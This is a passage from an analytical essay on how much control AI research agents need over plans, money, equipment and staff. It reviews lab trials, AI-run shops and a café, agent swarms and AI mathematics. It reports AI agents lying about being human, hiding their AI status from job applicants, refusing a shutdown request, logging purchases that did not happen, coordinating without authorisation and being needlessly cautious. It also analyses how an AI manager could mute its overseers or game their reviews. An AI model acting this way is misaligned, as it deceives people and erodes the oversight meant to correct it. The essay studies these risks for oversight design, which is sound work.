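The X-ray agents also rewrote the programs running the experiment while it was in progress, changing about 6,800 to 11,700 lines per session. Setting up took one scientist around two hours, compared with about six previously for a basic automated experiment there. Such experiments usually need three experts. Fixed limits on how far the motors could move were the main protection. The scientist could also immediately cut the agents off from the equipment by closing a connecting program.

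These safeguards protected the machine, but not the quality of the science. In the third session, the lead agent confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was 0.01 millimetres. The scientist noticed on a plot that the positions were still 0.05 millimetres apart, and another agent then found and fixed the fault in the code. The motor limits could not have caught the fault, because every position was safe.

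Luthra and colleagues suggest accepting low-risk decisions automatically and keeping human approval for safety-critical actions and matters of judgement. Their agents didn't always distinguish between the two well. The one running the equipment was so cautious that it asked permission to make a small change to a sample's name.

### Matching autonomy to the action

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues state more generally that the autonomy people grant an agent should depend on the cost, risk and reversibility of the action, and should increase only with more evidence that the agent is reliable. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, applies a simple version of this principle. Its agents may read anything and edit files in the user's own working folders without asking, but a person must approve every job they submit.

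Some invented figures show how the battery company could apply the rule. Suppose a chemist's review costs 30 euros in time and delay and always catches a mistake. If the AI has a 2 per cent chance of wasting 50 euros of solvent, the expected loss is 1 euro, so a review isn't worth it. If it has a 0.5 per cent chance of overheating a cell and causing 100,000 euros of damage, the expected loss is 500 euros, so the company should review every such test.

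To stop reviewing the heating tests, the company would need to know that the chance of an accident in each test was below 0.03 per cent. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 10,000 tests without an accident, or 500 years at twenty tests a year. The actions that most need evidence of reliability are often too rare to provide it, so the company will have to keep reviewing some of them indefinitely or find evidence elsewhere.

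One option is to test an agent's programs in simulation before they run on real equipment. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a trapped-ion experiment in which an agent writes its own control programs but needs a digital token to run them. The system issues the token automatically if the program stays within each device's limits in a simulated copy of the hardware. For sensitive actions, a person has to issue it. This works well for equipment that people can simulate accurately, but a battery that is about to catch fire is harder to simulate.

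An action can be irreversible even if it takes little effort and poses no physical danger. Publishing an electrolyte formula takes a second, but the company can't take the information back once competitors have seen it. Under the roadmap's rule, the AI might reasonably mix solvents on its own but still need a person's approval to publish a formula.

### When people carry out the plan

The company could also take the equipment away from the AI entirely. The AI would write the protocols and technicians would follow them, as the researchers did when they filled the plate for the dye experiment. The AI's plans would then have physical effects only if a person carried them out.

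One objection is that having people do the physical work gives no protection if they can't judge the plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, makes this case in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that a very capable AI's output takes effect through a world that people only partly understand, so they can't tell by inspecting the output whether its effects will be good. In one of his scenarios, people perform every physical step. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone who has no idea what is going on to mix the proteins.

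This is a strong objection to relying on human hands alone. It is weaker for normal science, where people can often check the steps one at a time. Liu and colleagues could check their agent's work on the dye without trusting its reasoning. Three chemists reviewed its identification of the product, the team made a pure sample that matched, and the instrument maker's software picked the same best well. The battery company's chemists can look up the hazards of each solvent and repeat any measurement they doubt.

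Checking each step can still fail, because acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result, as they did at OpenAI, and approval can become a formality when people have to give it all day. If the chemists refused every step they couldn't explain, they would lose the AI's most surprising ideas, as they would under MONA. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger the more the AI's value depends on such ideas.

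A second reply is that the company can limit the instruments regardless of the plan. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), where agents also ran experiments on spins in diamond, the user and the agent agree on a range for every setting before work begins. Ordinary software then rejects any proposal that goes outside a range or leaves a setting out. The software doesn't have to understand the experiment, so it will reject a temperature above its range even if the agent has a brilliant argument for it.

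But a temperature that is safe with one solvent may ignite another, so the company would have to limit combinations as well as individual settings. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a machine for making thin coatings whose built-in limits constrain the agent, but whose safety software has no model of the coating process. The checks in the dye experiment have a similar gap, because they control which requests reach the instrument but don't assess whether the chemistry is hazardous. An instrument also can't limit what people do with a substance after they remove it.

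Together, the two replies are fairly convincing for the electrolyte search, as long as it uses small amounts of familiar chemicals. They would be much less convincing if the AI proposed a compound nobody had made before, or if it understood its supervisors well enough to predict what they would approve. They also deal mainly with physical harm. A protocol could be safe and still include 200 unnecessary tests that help justify buying more machines. The technicians can confirm that each test is safe, but they may have to trust the AI's claim that the test is worth doing.

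## What changes when the researcher directs people?

The battery company's technicians may have to take the AI's word that a test is worth doing. They would find its word harder to question if the AI also assigned their work, wrote their performance reviews and had a say in who kept a job. Unlike money and machines, the people an AI manages may also be responsible for overseeing it, so influence over them is itself a form of power.

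### What managing a team involves

Someone who coordinates a research team has to predict what people will do. If a technician tends to skip the last drying step when she is in a hurry, a good manager won't leave her with forty cells on a Friday afternoon. The manager also has to persuade people, such as a chemist who has spent a year on a solvent that keeps failing. Other parts of the job are rewarding people with bonuses, interesting work or authorship, and settling disputes when two chemists want the same charging machines.

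The AI also has to keep some information from some people. The outside safety firm doesn't need the formula, and staff shouldn't see each other's salaries. A chemist who grades worn electrodes by eye will grade them more fairly if she doesn't know which mixture each one came from.

All of this is ordinary management, but the skills involved are much more useful for escaping supervision than skill with a pipette. A manager who can predict which technician will skip a step can probably also predict which one won't check an invoice. An AI that the company rewards for its team's results would get constant practice at finding out what makes people work harder, and it might also learn what makes them stop asking questions.

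Goodwill is useful to an AI manager much as money is. People who like the manager, or depend on it, are more likely to lend it machines, believe its forecasts and argue against switching it off. The AI has a reason to build up either one only if its goal extends far enough into the future, so a system that starts afresh every morning has no reason to win the chief chemist's loyalty for next year.

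### When the staff are also the overseers

Suppose the AI is considering an unapproved purchase, and each of three employees independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 66 per cent. In the instrument-buying model, the manager with the open-ended goal would accept a risk of up to 17 per cent over ten periods, so it would not buy.

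Now suppose the AI writes the three employees' reviews, and this makes the employees so reluctant to cause trouble that each one's chance of reporting falls to 5 per cent. The chance that at least one of them reports is then about 14 per cent, and the purchase is worth making, even though the AI's goal, budget and access haven't changed.

Employees often keep quiet about a human boss who decides their bonuses, even if the boss never asks them to, and they might do the same for an AI without being threatened. The company's limits on money and equipment depend partly on people being willing to report breaches, so an AI's control over those people weakens those limits too.

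### Keeping knowledge of people out of the system

A drastic way to stop an AI from manipulating its overseers is to keep it from learning much about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged AI safety researchers to put more effort into such systems. By "human models" they meant what a system learns about human preferences or thinking, for example from what people say, do or approve of.

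Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that audits are less reliable when the AI knows what persuades people. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and the design looks good to the people who check it. If the AI knows a lot about transit and little about people, the design probably looks good because it is good. If the AI also knows what people find convincing, it may have tailored the design to persuade the checkers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests. Her score goes up, but it becomes a worse guide to how well she knows the subject.

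Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI's screening plans for the battery company are good, and that the company's chemists approve 90 per cent of the good plans and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then 90 per cent of the approved plans are good. If the AI knows the chemists well enough to get 60 per cent of its bad plans approved, that share falls to 60 per cent, although the chemists are checking as carefully as before.

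Leaving out human models wouldn't solve this completely, because each time checkers reject a flawed design and engineers modify the system, the process favours systems whose flaws the checkers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure on a system that models its checkers directly.

They also worry about bugs. If programmers accidentally reversed a system's objective, a system that cared about solving puzzles would probably do less harm than one that accurately understood what people want. A system that understands people well is also close to one that can manipulate them, so a small design error could turn the first into the second.

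In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a more specific proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. Hubinger thought such a model might still solve problems like protein folding, and that the economic gains could easily exceed those from any other advanced AI. His proposal is close to the hope for a transformative AI that keeps to normal science, but it restricts what the AI knows about, while Kuhn's term "normal science" concerns the kind of problem it works on.

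Hubinger thought that, despite the restriction, the most capable STEM AIs would probably still have instrumental incentives that set them against people, but would be much worse at tricking anyone. Even this protection could fail, because a model restricted to science might build another model that reasons about people. He also pointed out that a STEM AI couldn't help with research on aligning AI with human aims, so it might speed up dangerous technology without speeding up safety work.

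### Why it is hard to leave people out

Scientific writing contains a lot of information about people. A chemistry paper shows who did the work, who funded it, whose earlier result the authors doubt and how they hope to persuade a sceptical reviewer. Even the phrase "stirred overnight" is a clue to chemists' working hours. Developers can train a system on measurements instead, as DeepMind largely did with AlphaFold, but such a system can't read the literature. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever set it.

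A system that knew little about people would also be harder to instruct. Each yes-or-no fact about what the company wants can at best halve the list of possible responses to a request, so it takes about twenty such facts to narrow a million responses to one. A request for "a better electrolyte" leaves most of these facts unstated, such as that the company doesn't want a mixture that poisons its factory workers or depends on a solvent only one supplier makes. A system that understands people can fill in much of this itself, but then it has the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to leave out.

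Normal science reduces the difficulty because researchers already agree on rules for what counts as a solution to a puzzle. But the rules of electrochemistry don't cover factory workers, so somebody would still have to write the rules about them.

Competition also makes this approach hard to adopt. An AI built without models of humans will probably be a less useful product, so the approach seems to need either broad agreement among developers or one developer far enough ahead to accept that disadvantage. Recent research agents have not followed it. Those in the dye and X-ray experiments, for example, ran on Claude models, which learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A system that knew nothing about people also couldn't direct a team, so the company would have to give that job to someone else.

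A weaker version of the idea is easier to adopt. A language model may know a lot about people in general without knowing that the chief chemist approves nearly everything on Fridays. If the company keeps staff messages, performance records and past approvals away from the AI that writes the plans, the chemist's judgement stays more independent of that AI. But an AI that directs the staff needs much of this information to do its job, so the company would do better not to have the same system manage the chemists and submit plans for their approval.

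### AI managers in shops and a café

AI systems have already managed people on a small scale, though in shops rather than laboratories. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from the start-up Andon Labs. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Customers dealt with Claudius over Slack, so they could try to persuade it just by sending a message.

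In the trial's second phase, Anthropic used newer models and put an AI "CEO", Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items halved. But Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspected that the shop had started to make money in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than Cash did.

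Claudius also tried to hire someone without permission. In response to a staff member's report of thefts from the shop, it asked them to become its security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When another staff member pointed out that it had no authority to employ people, it backed off and said the CEO would have to approve.

In another incident, staff were voting on a name for the CEO agent when some of them persuaded Claudius to announce that a colleague, Mihir, had won the actual job. The people running the trial had to take back control. Anyone who can persuade an AI manager gains some of its authority, so a chemist at the battery company might get more machine time by pleading with the manager than by making better cells.

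Andon Labs later let AI agents choose human staff. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company leased a San Francisco shop for three years at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna handling hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while attendants greet customers and restock the shelves.

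Luna advertised the jobs online, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that Luna didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless someone asked. Luna explained that mentioning this in the listing would confuse candidates and put good ones off. This is a small example of a manager withholding information from people because disclosing it would interfere with its task.

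In August 2026 Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had gone no further than giving warnings and arranging extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

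The Next Web identifies the model behind Luna as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs, in a post reproduced by the Telugu newspaper Sakshi, says it was Claude Opus 4.8 and claims that most models would have done the same. One case can't support that claim, and because people prompted the decision, the case is very weak evidence of how harsh an AI boss would be.

Luna also had less power over its staff than its title suggests. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*), so the trial doesn't show whether employees would keep quiet about an AI that controlled their income. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists lying and surveillance of employees among Luna's failings. That entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence by itself, but The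 Next Web also mentions that Luna runs the shop partly through security cameras.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* says it handles nearly everything, including hiring, except making and serving the coffee. Sprudge, a coffee news site, reported that Mona often messaged staff outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden. The café nevertheless passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, according to Lichtenberg.

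Mona, an AI managing a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the baristas started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf displaying Mona's strange purchases to customers. Staff who make fun of their manager in front of customers would probably also report it.

### Being able to influence people and wanting to

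These agents were mediocre managers, but language models can already match or beat people at persuasion in some settings. A chemist who has worked with a system for a year knows its record, unlike a stranger who talks to it once. She would be harder to persuade if its forecasts had been poor, and perhaps too easy to persuade if they had been good.

Persuasion tests measure only ability, because persuading people is the assigned task. There is much less evidence that AI systems want influence for its own sake or for some later purpose. Luna hid from applicants that it was an AI to fill a job, and Claudius offered a wage to stop thefts. Both cases fit the pattern Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found in their tests, where agents took forbidden shortcuts mostly to finish the task.

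The behaviour that looks most like a wish for control comes from a test by Fortune's journalists. Lichtenberg reports that about 25 of them tried to trip up Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. When one asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a person, it refused. Petersson, smiling, suggested it might have a self-preservation instinct. But Vendo had also refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, and an agent that any user could switch off would be easy to sabotage. Refusing the same request from Andon Labs would have been much more worrying.

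After dozens of people sent Vendo requests at once, it also recorded items as bought when they weren't. Overload explains the mistake better than deceit does, but the notes would still have misled anyone who relied on them.

Researchers could look for a wish for influence more directly by adding a condition like the useless shortcut in those tests. For example, they could let an AI manager choose which of two equally competent chemists will review its work next month, when one of them approves nearly everything. The choice should not affect the present task. If the AI consistently picked the lenient reviewer, or began doing her favours, that would be evidence of an interest in influence beyond the task. The shop trials had no such comparison, so the lack of reports of this behaviour is only mildly reassuring.

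### Would a staff of AI agents remove the problem?

The battery company could replace its chemists and technicians with AI agents, as some research groups already do for computational work. The AI manager would then have fewer human colleagues to manipulate, and nobody's career would depend on an AI's reviews. The company could also read every message it knew about.

The manager would also have fewer colleagues who might report it. If its staff were copies of it with the same two-year goal, it wouldn't need to persuade them of anything. Even well-meaning copies are poor at checking each other's work. Three human reviewers who each have a 70 per cent chance of catching a mistake, and whose errors are unrelated, will together catch it about 97 per cent of the time. Three copies with the same individual chance that all miss the same things will still catch it only 70 per cent of the time. Claudius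 and Seymour Cash had this problem when deciding on discounts.

The company also can't assume that agents will coordinate only when it wants them to, since in July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents worked together in ways that nobody had authorised. The manager would still have human overseers on the board, but its ability to persuade them would matter more because fewer people would be watching.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) of Purdue University tried running research with very little human involvement. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and had proposed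 laboratory experiments in a sixth.

Much of the output looked like the incremental work that most scientists spend their careers on, so it is a fair test of normal science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and a computer verified some of the proofs. But they estimated that a full review would take them months, so their oversight fell behind without anyone needing to manipulate them.

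They expect people to fall further behind, and they think no single organisation can slow the agents down. But they distinguish keeping up from staying in control. No chess player can follow what the best chess programs do, yet people still decide what to use the programs for. They therefore reject the idea of simply accepting whatever the agents produce, for several reasons:

- A correct result can still be dangerous, and a review that asks only whether it is correct, new and useful won't catch this.
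- A field that nobody understands can't notice that it is heading in the wrong direction, especially if its agents share the same errors.
- Someone always chooses the problems. In their runs it was the agents, and at a larger scale that choice would set a field's agenda without anyone having decided to hand it over.
- A field that stops training people who understand it can't quickly start again.

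They argue that people can stay in control if they set each run's goals, can stop it, and understand the field well enough to check a sample of the results. Machine checks and agent reviewers with a known error rate would check most of the rest. They would put the strongest limits on laboratories, dangerous materials, the largest computing runs and the decision to rely on a result. They admit that none of these limits is secure and that they don't specialise in building them. Their evidence comes mostly from theory, where a mistake does little physical harm.

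Random sampling is better at detecting widespread errors than a single falsified result. Suppose the battery company's agents produce 1,000 results and 2 per cent are wrong. If the chemists check 150 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, which would give them a reason to look harder. But if only one result is wrong, because an agent falsified it to justify a purchase, they have a 15 per cent chance of checking it. They would have to check the results that lead to large purchases separately.

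The chemists who check the results also shouldn't work for the AI manager, or they would be reluctant to report problems, as happened with the earlier safeguards. They need a complete list of the results, and the agents must not be able to edit it, because a random sample can't include a result that somebody has left off the list.

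## Which of these features does transformative normal science need?

Six cases give some idea of how much control over plans, money, equipment and staff an AI needs to do useful science. In the first, people ran everything without AI. In the other five, an AI system did part of the scientific work, and people kept different amounts of control.

### Groves and Oppenheimer

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, was closer to normal science than its results suggest. Physicists already accepted the basic theory of nuclear fission when the army took over in 1942. They lacked precise measurements, a way to make enough uranium-235 or plutonium, and a design that would bring the explosive material together fast enough.

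General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the programme from September 1942. In his first days he approved the purchase of land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for the uranium plants. He also got the highest priority rating for scarce materials by threatening to recommend that the president abandon the project because the War Production Board wouldn't cooperate. He chose sites and contractors, spent about $2 billion, and had around 125,000 people working under him at the peak.

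Groves picked the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs. In the summer of 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the gun-like design they had planned for it. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and the first test a year later used this method. He could redirect the science, but Groves controlled the programme's money and the plutonium plants, and the president decided whether to use the bomb.

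Groves wanted scarce metals only to build the bomb, so his threat is a clear example of an instrumental incentive. He also had unusual means, because few people were in a position to question him. To keep the work secret, he told each group only what it needed for its own part, and nearly all of Congress knew nothing about the programme. The programme certainly needed all four features, but the war probably explains why one person held so many of them. Oppenheimer got past the worst scientific obstacle with far fewer.

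### Systems that predict, search or propose

AlphaFold is probably the best candidate so far for a transformative result from AI, and the system itself had none of the four features. DeepMind's staff chose the problem and worked on it for several years, and the company paid for the computing. They trained the system on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. It was tested in an outside competition, where teams predicted structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published. AlphaFold took in a sequence of amino acids and returned a shape, and biologists decided what to do with it.

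But producing those 170,000 structures took decades and required grants, laboratories, X-ray machines, doctoral students and managers. Most of that work was done before AlphaFold existed. The battery company is unlikely to find a public archive of electrolyte data as large and reliable.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has a little more freedom. People supply a program to improve and a scoring test that a computer can run. Language models propose changes, the computer scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. The system found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

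AlphaEvolve chooses thousands of experiments, but each one consists of running a program. People still decide which score to improve and whether to use the result. Much of the management is writing the test that produces the score, because the search will go in the wrong direction if the score leaves out something people care about.

A computer can't score a new drug this way, so Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, relied on human experimenters. FutureHouse gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, suggested helping certain cells in the retina to clear away debris, and proposed drugs to try. People tested them on cells, and Robin analysed the data and proposed the next experiment. It settled on ripasudil, which doctors already prescribe for another eye disease. Google's co-scientist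 works similarly. Its agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses for a goal that a scientist has written, and laboratories test some of them.

Neither system needed a robot, a budget or a staff to produce ideas worth testing. But finding out whether ripasudil helps patients would take clinical trials, which involve years of planning and a lot of money and people, and nobody gave Robin the job of running them.

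### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had proved that such a flow can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

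OpenAI's staff made several important decisions. After hearing a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and a few easier questions. They told some groups to look for a proof that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth and others to look for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents then settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, so they moved agents to it from the others and gave them that solution. Later they passed useful ideas between the groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

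The agents found the mathematical route themselves, but people decided where the computing power went. The Navier–Stokes work used a lot of it, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) puts the cost of the work in the millions of dollars. More computing power can help find a proof just as it can help find an electrolyte, so even an agent that cares only about mathematics could have a reason to want more. These agents didn't need to seek it, because the staff gave it to them once the problem looked promising.

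It is not entirely clear how much credit the system deserves. The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

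OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step. The Lean version is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but weaker evidence that the paper's proof is correct. For example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a version in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the theorem even though the original argument was wrong.

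They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. For instance, the paper bounds a function and its derivatives using four more derivatives of the input than it bounds in the output. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof takes a different route. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Clay Institute has not recognised either. Before it can recognise a solution, the solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, stay published for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*.

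### The diamond-spin laboratory

The case that comes closest to an AI running its own laboratory is from the Institute of Science Tokyo. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (October 2026), Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues divided a physics study among AI agents with the job titles of a research group. Several proposers suggested questions, and a principal investigator (PI) judged the suggestions and developed the theory. A computational researcher checked the mathematics on a supercomputer, an experimentalist wrote the control software and took the measurements, and a manager passed documents between the others. Independent reviewers read the final manuscript. The agents ran on several models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

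People assembled the apparatus and wrote a description of what it could do. They asked the proposers for a theoretical contribution to information science in which physics was essential. They also set up a separate safety agent with fixed operating limits, including maximum voltage and power, and this agent had to approve the experiment before it ran.

The apparatus measures defects in diamond, each consisting of a nitrogen atom beside a gap in the crystal. Each defect has a spin, a quantum property that researchers can change with microwave pulses and read from the light the diamond gives off. The behaviour of a large group of spins is hard to predict, because each responds slightly differently to the same pulse and nobody knows how these differences are distributed.

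The agents spent a long time finding a question. Over about 30 hours the PI rejected 75 proposals and accepted nothing from the first 17 batches. Some repeated known results or contained logical errors, and others were trivial or impossible to test with the equipment. The proposers couldn't see each other's work and kept arriving at the same few ideas, which accounted for 52 of the first 56 fresh proposals. The manager noticed this and added those ideas to a list of exclusions, and the next nine proposals covered seven new directions.

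The winning proposal came from a rejected idea that the PI had named as the best starting point. New proposers reworked it into a question about calibration, which means measuring the response to some pulse sequences to predict the response to others. They asked how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the average response to every sequence of up to L pulses when the errors of the individual spins are unknown. The proposal showed that 8L² + 6L + 1 are enough. The PI proved that L² + 1 are enough and necessary, which cut the number for three pulses from 91 to 10.

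The PI was just as strict with the first experimental design. It would have used measurements of nine three-pulse sequences to predict four others, but ordinary interpolation between the nine could have made the same predictions, so success would not have supported the new law. The manager suggested redesigning the experiment rather than giving up, and the PI chose five three-pulse sequences and five shorter ones. With this design, the law and the interpolation methods made different predictions for the four withheld sequences. The PI fixed the pass marks before anyone collected data.

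The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria, but two control measurements, which checked that the signal stayed the same when it should, failed. The experimentalist found that the signal rose by 7.6 per cent over the morning and jumped by another 2.9 per cent at 11:48, when someone in the laboratory switched on the lights. The PI ruled the run inconclusive and kept the original criteria. The agents tried two shorter procedures, the second of which passed. They then ran the experiment for six hours with the measurements in a randomised order, and every check passed. They measured 40.0 for the main comparison, where the law had predicted 39.7 and the interpolation methods had predicted zero.

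This is good evidence that AI agents can run the whole cycle of a small experimental study and keep to a test even when that means giving up a favourable result. It is weaker evidence of judgement under temptation, because the protocol already required the PI to call a run inconclusive if a control failed, and nothing suggests that the PI stood to gain from a success. The only account comes from the system's developers and covers one investigation. The raw counts also stayed on the instrument's computer, so the PI judged the data from the experimentalist's reports, and the experimentalist had an opportunity to mislead it.

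The lights are also relevant to power-seeking. Control over the room would have helped the experiment, as with the undisturbed battery tests, and a person in the agents' position might have locked the door or put up a sign. The agents instead chose a measuring procedure that was less sensitive to changes in the light. They could do this partly because each measurement was short and easy to repeat. Someone testing a single battery cell that had reached its nine-hundredth charge could not shuffle the order and start again that afternoon.

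### Who held what

| Case | Planning horizon | Money, equipment and computing power | Physical work | Directing people | Direction-setting | Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About three years, planned by people | Groves | Staff and contractors | Groves, with Oppenheimer at Los Alamos | Oppenheimer, within Groves's priorities | Groves, his superiors and the president |
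| AlphaFold | Several years, planned by people | DeepMind's staff | None by the AI | DeepMind's managers | DeepMind's staff | DeepMind's staff |
| AlphaEvolve | One search at a time | Google's staff | None | Google's managers | People chose the problem and the test, and the AI chose what to try | Google's staff |
| Robin | A few rounds of experiments | FutureHouse's staff | Human experimenters | FutureHouse's managers | People chose the disease, and the AI chose the ideas | FutureHouse's staff |
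| Navier–Stokes | About 88 hours | OpenAI's staff | None | OpenAI's managers | People chose the problems, and the agents found the route | OpenAI's staff |
| Diamond spins | Hours to days | People supplied it, and agents used it | Agents, within fixed limits | No people under the agents | People wrote the brief, and agents chose the question and the experiments | AI agents, within limits set by people |

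None of the AI systems raised money, hired anyone or gave orders to staff, and only the diamond agents operated physical equipment. The systems chose many of the experiments, and the diamond agents also chose their research question. In the two cases with the largest effects on the world, the Manhattan Project and AlphaFold, people were responsible for every feature.

So transformative normal science seems to need all four features somewhere in the programme, but an AI can make a large contribution with none of them. We can't tell from these cases how much more an AI could do with greater control, because people decided in advance not to give it that control. The cases also vary greatly in importance. The agents' calibration law is a real result if it holds up, but it will not change the economy. The same is probably true of much pure mathematics. OpenAI announced in October that a model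 had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The physicist Edward Witten called this a "very important milestone" but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

### Barnett and Gillen's case for goals in the world

Barnett and Gillen would not find this record very reassuring, because their argument is about what an AI has to be like to do large-scale science at all. They think planning for every possible obstacle in advance would take far too much computing, so the AI has to find a way round each one as it arises. To do that, it needs some way to recognise which actions lead to success, so they expect it to have a future outcome as its goal.

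They define such a goal by what it ignores. In symbols slightly different from theirs, if S is the later state of the world and A the actions that led there, then

P(success | S, A) = P(success | S).

Success at an outcome goal depends only on how things turn out, whereas compliance with a rule such as "always follow this procedure" depends on the actions themselves. Barnett and Gillen accept that an AI can have both kinds of goal, but they think an AI searching creatively for a way to its outcome can easily get round simple rules. For example, someone who may not tell an outright lie can still mislead people by leaving things out.

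The diamond laboratory supports part of this. Nobody had told the agents what to do if a colleague switched on the lights. They found out why the checks had failed and worked out a new procedure because they were trying to complete a valid test. But the definition fits the PI badly. If the PI had only wanted measurements that agreed with the law, the first run would have been enough. The PI rejected that run because of how the agents had obtained the numbers, so the rule about controls held in this one case, with little at stake.

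Navier–Stokes is a harder case for Barnett and Gillen. They include the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in their examples of large projects, and a ninety-year-old problem seems comparable. The agents plainly worked towards an outcome nobody had a recipe for, but that outcome was a proof, which they could reach without changing anything outside the computers. Barnett and Gillen could answer that mathematics presents a narrower range of obstacles than curing cancer, which also involves patients, suppliers and regulators. They could add that a developer's announcement is not the first place to look for signs of unwanted goals. Both replies are reasonable, but the first concedes that some very hard research doesn't need an AI that pursues outcomes in the wider world.

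Their point about learning is more troublesome. An AI doing new science will need facts and skills that it didn't get in training, and they think it will have to decide for itself what to learn. If people make that decision, they have to understand the problem, which slows the work down. If they do what the AI suggests, the AI is "using the human as a puppet". OpenAI's staff did steer the Navier–Stokes agents, but they could do so without understanding the proof in detail. They looked at which problems had been solved and used another AI system to summarise the useful ideas.

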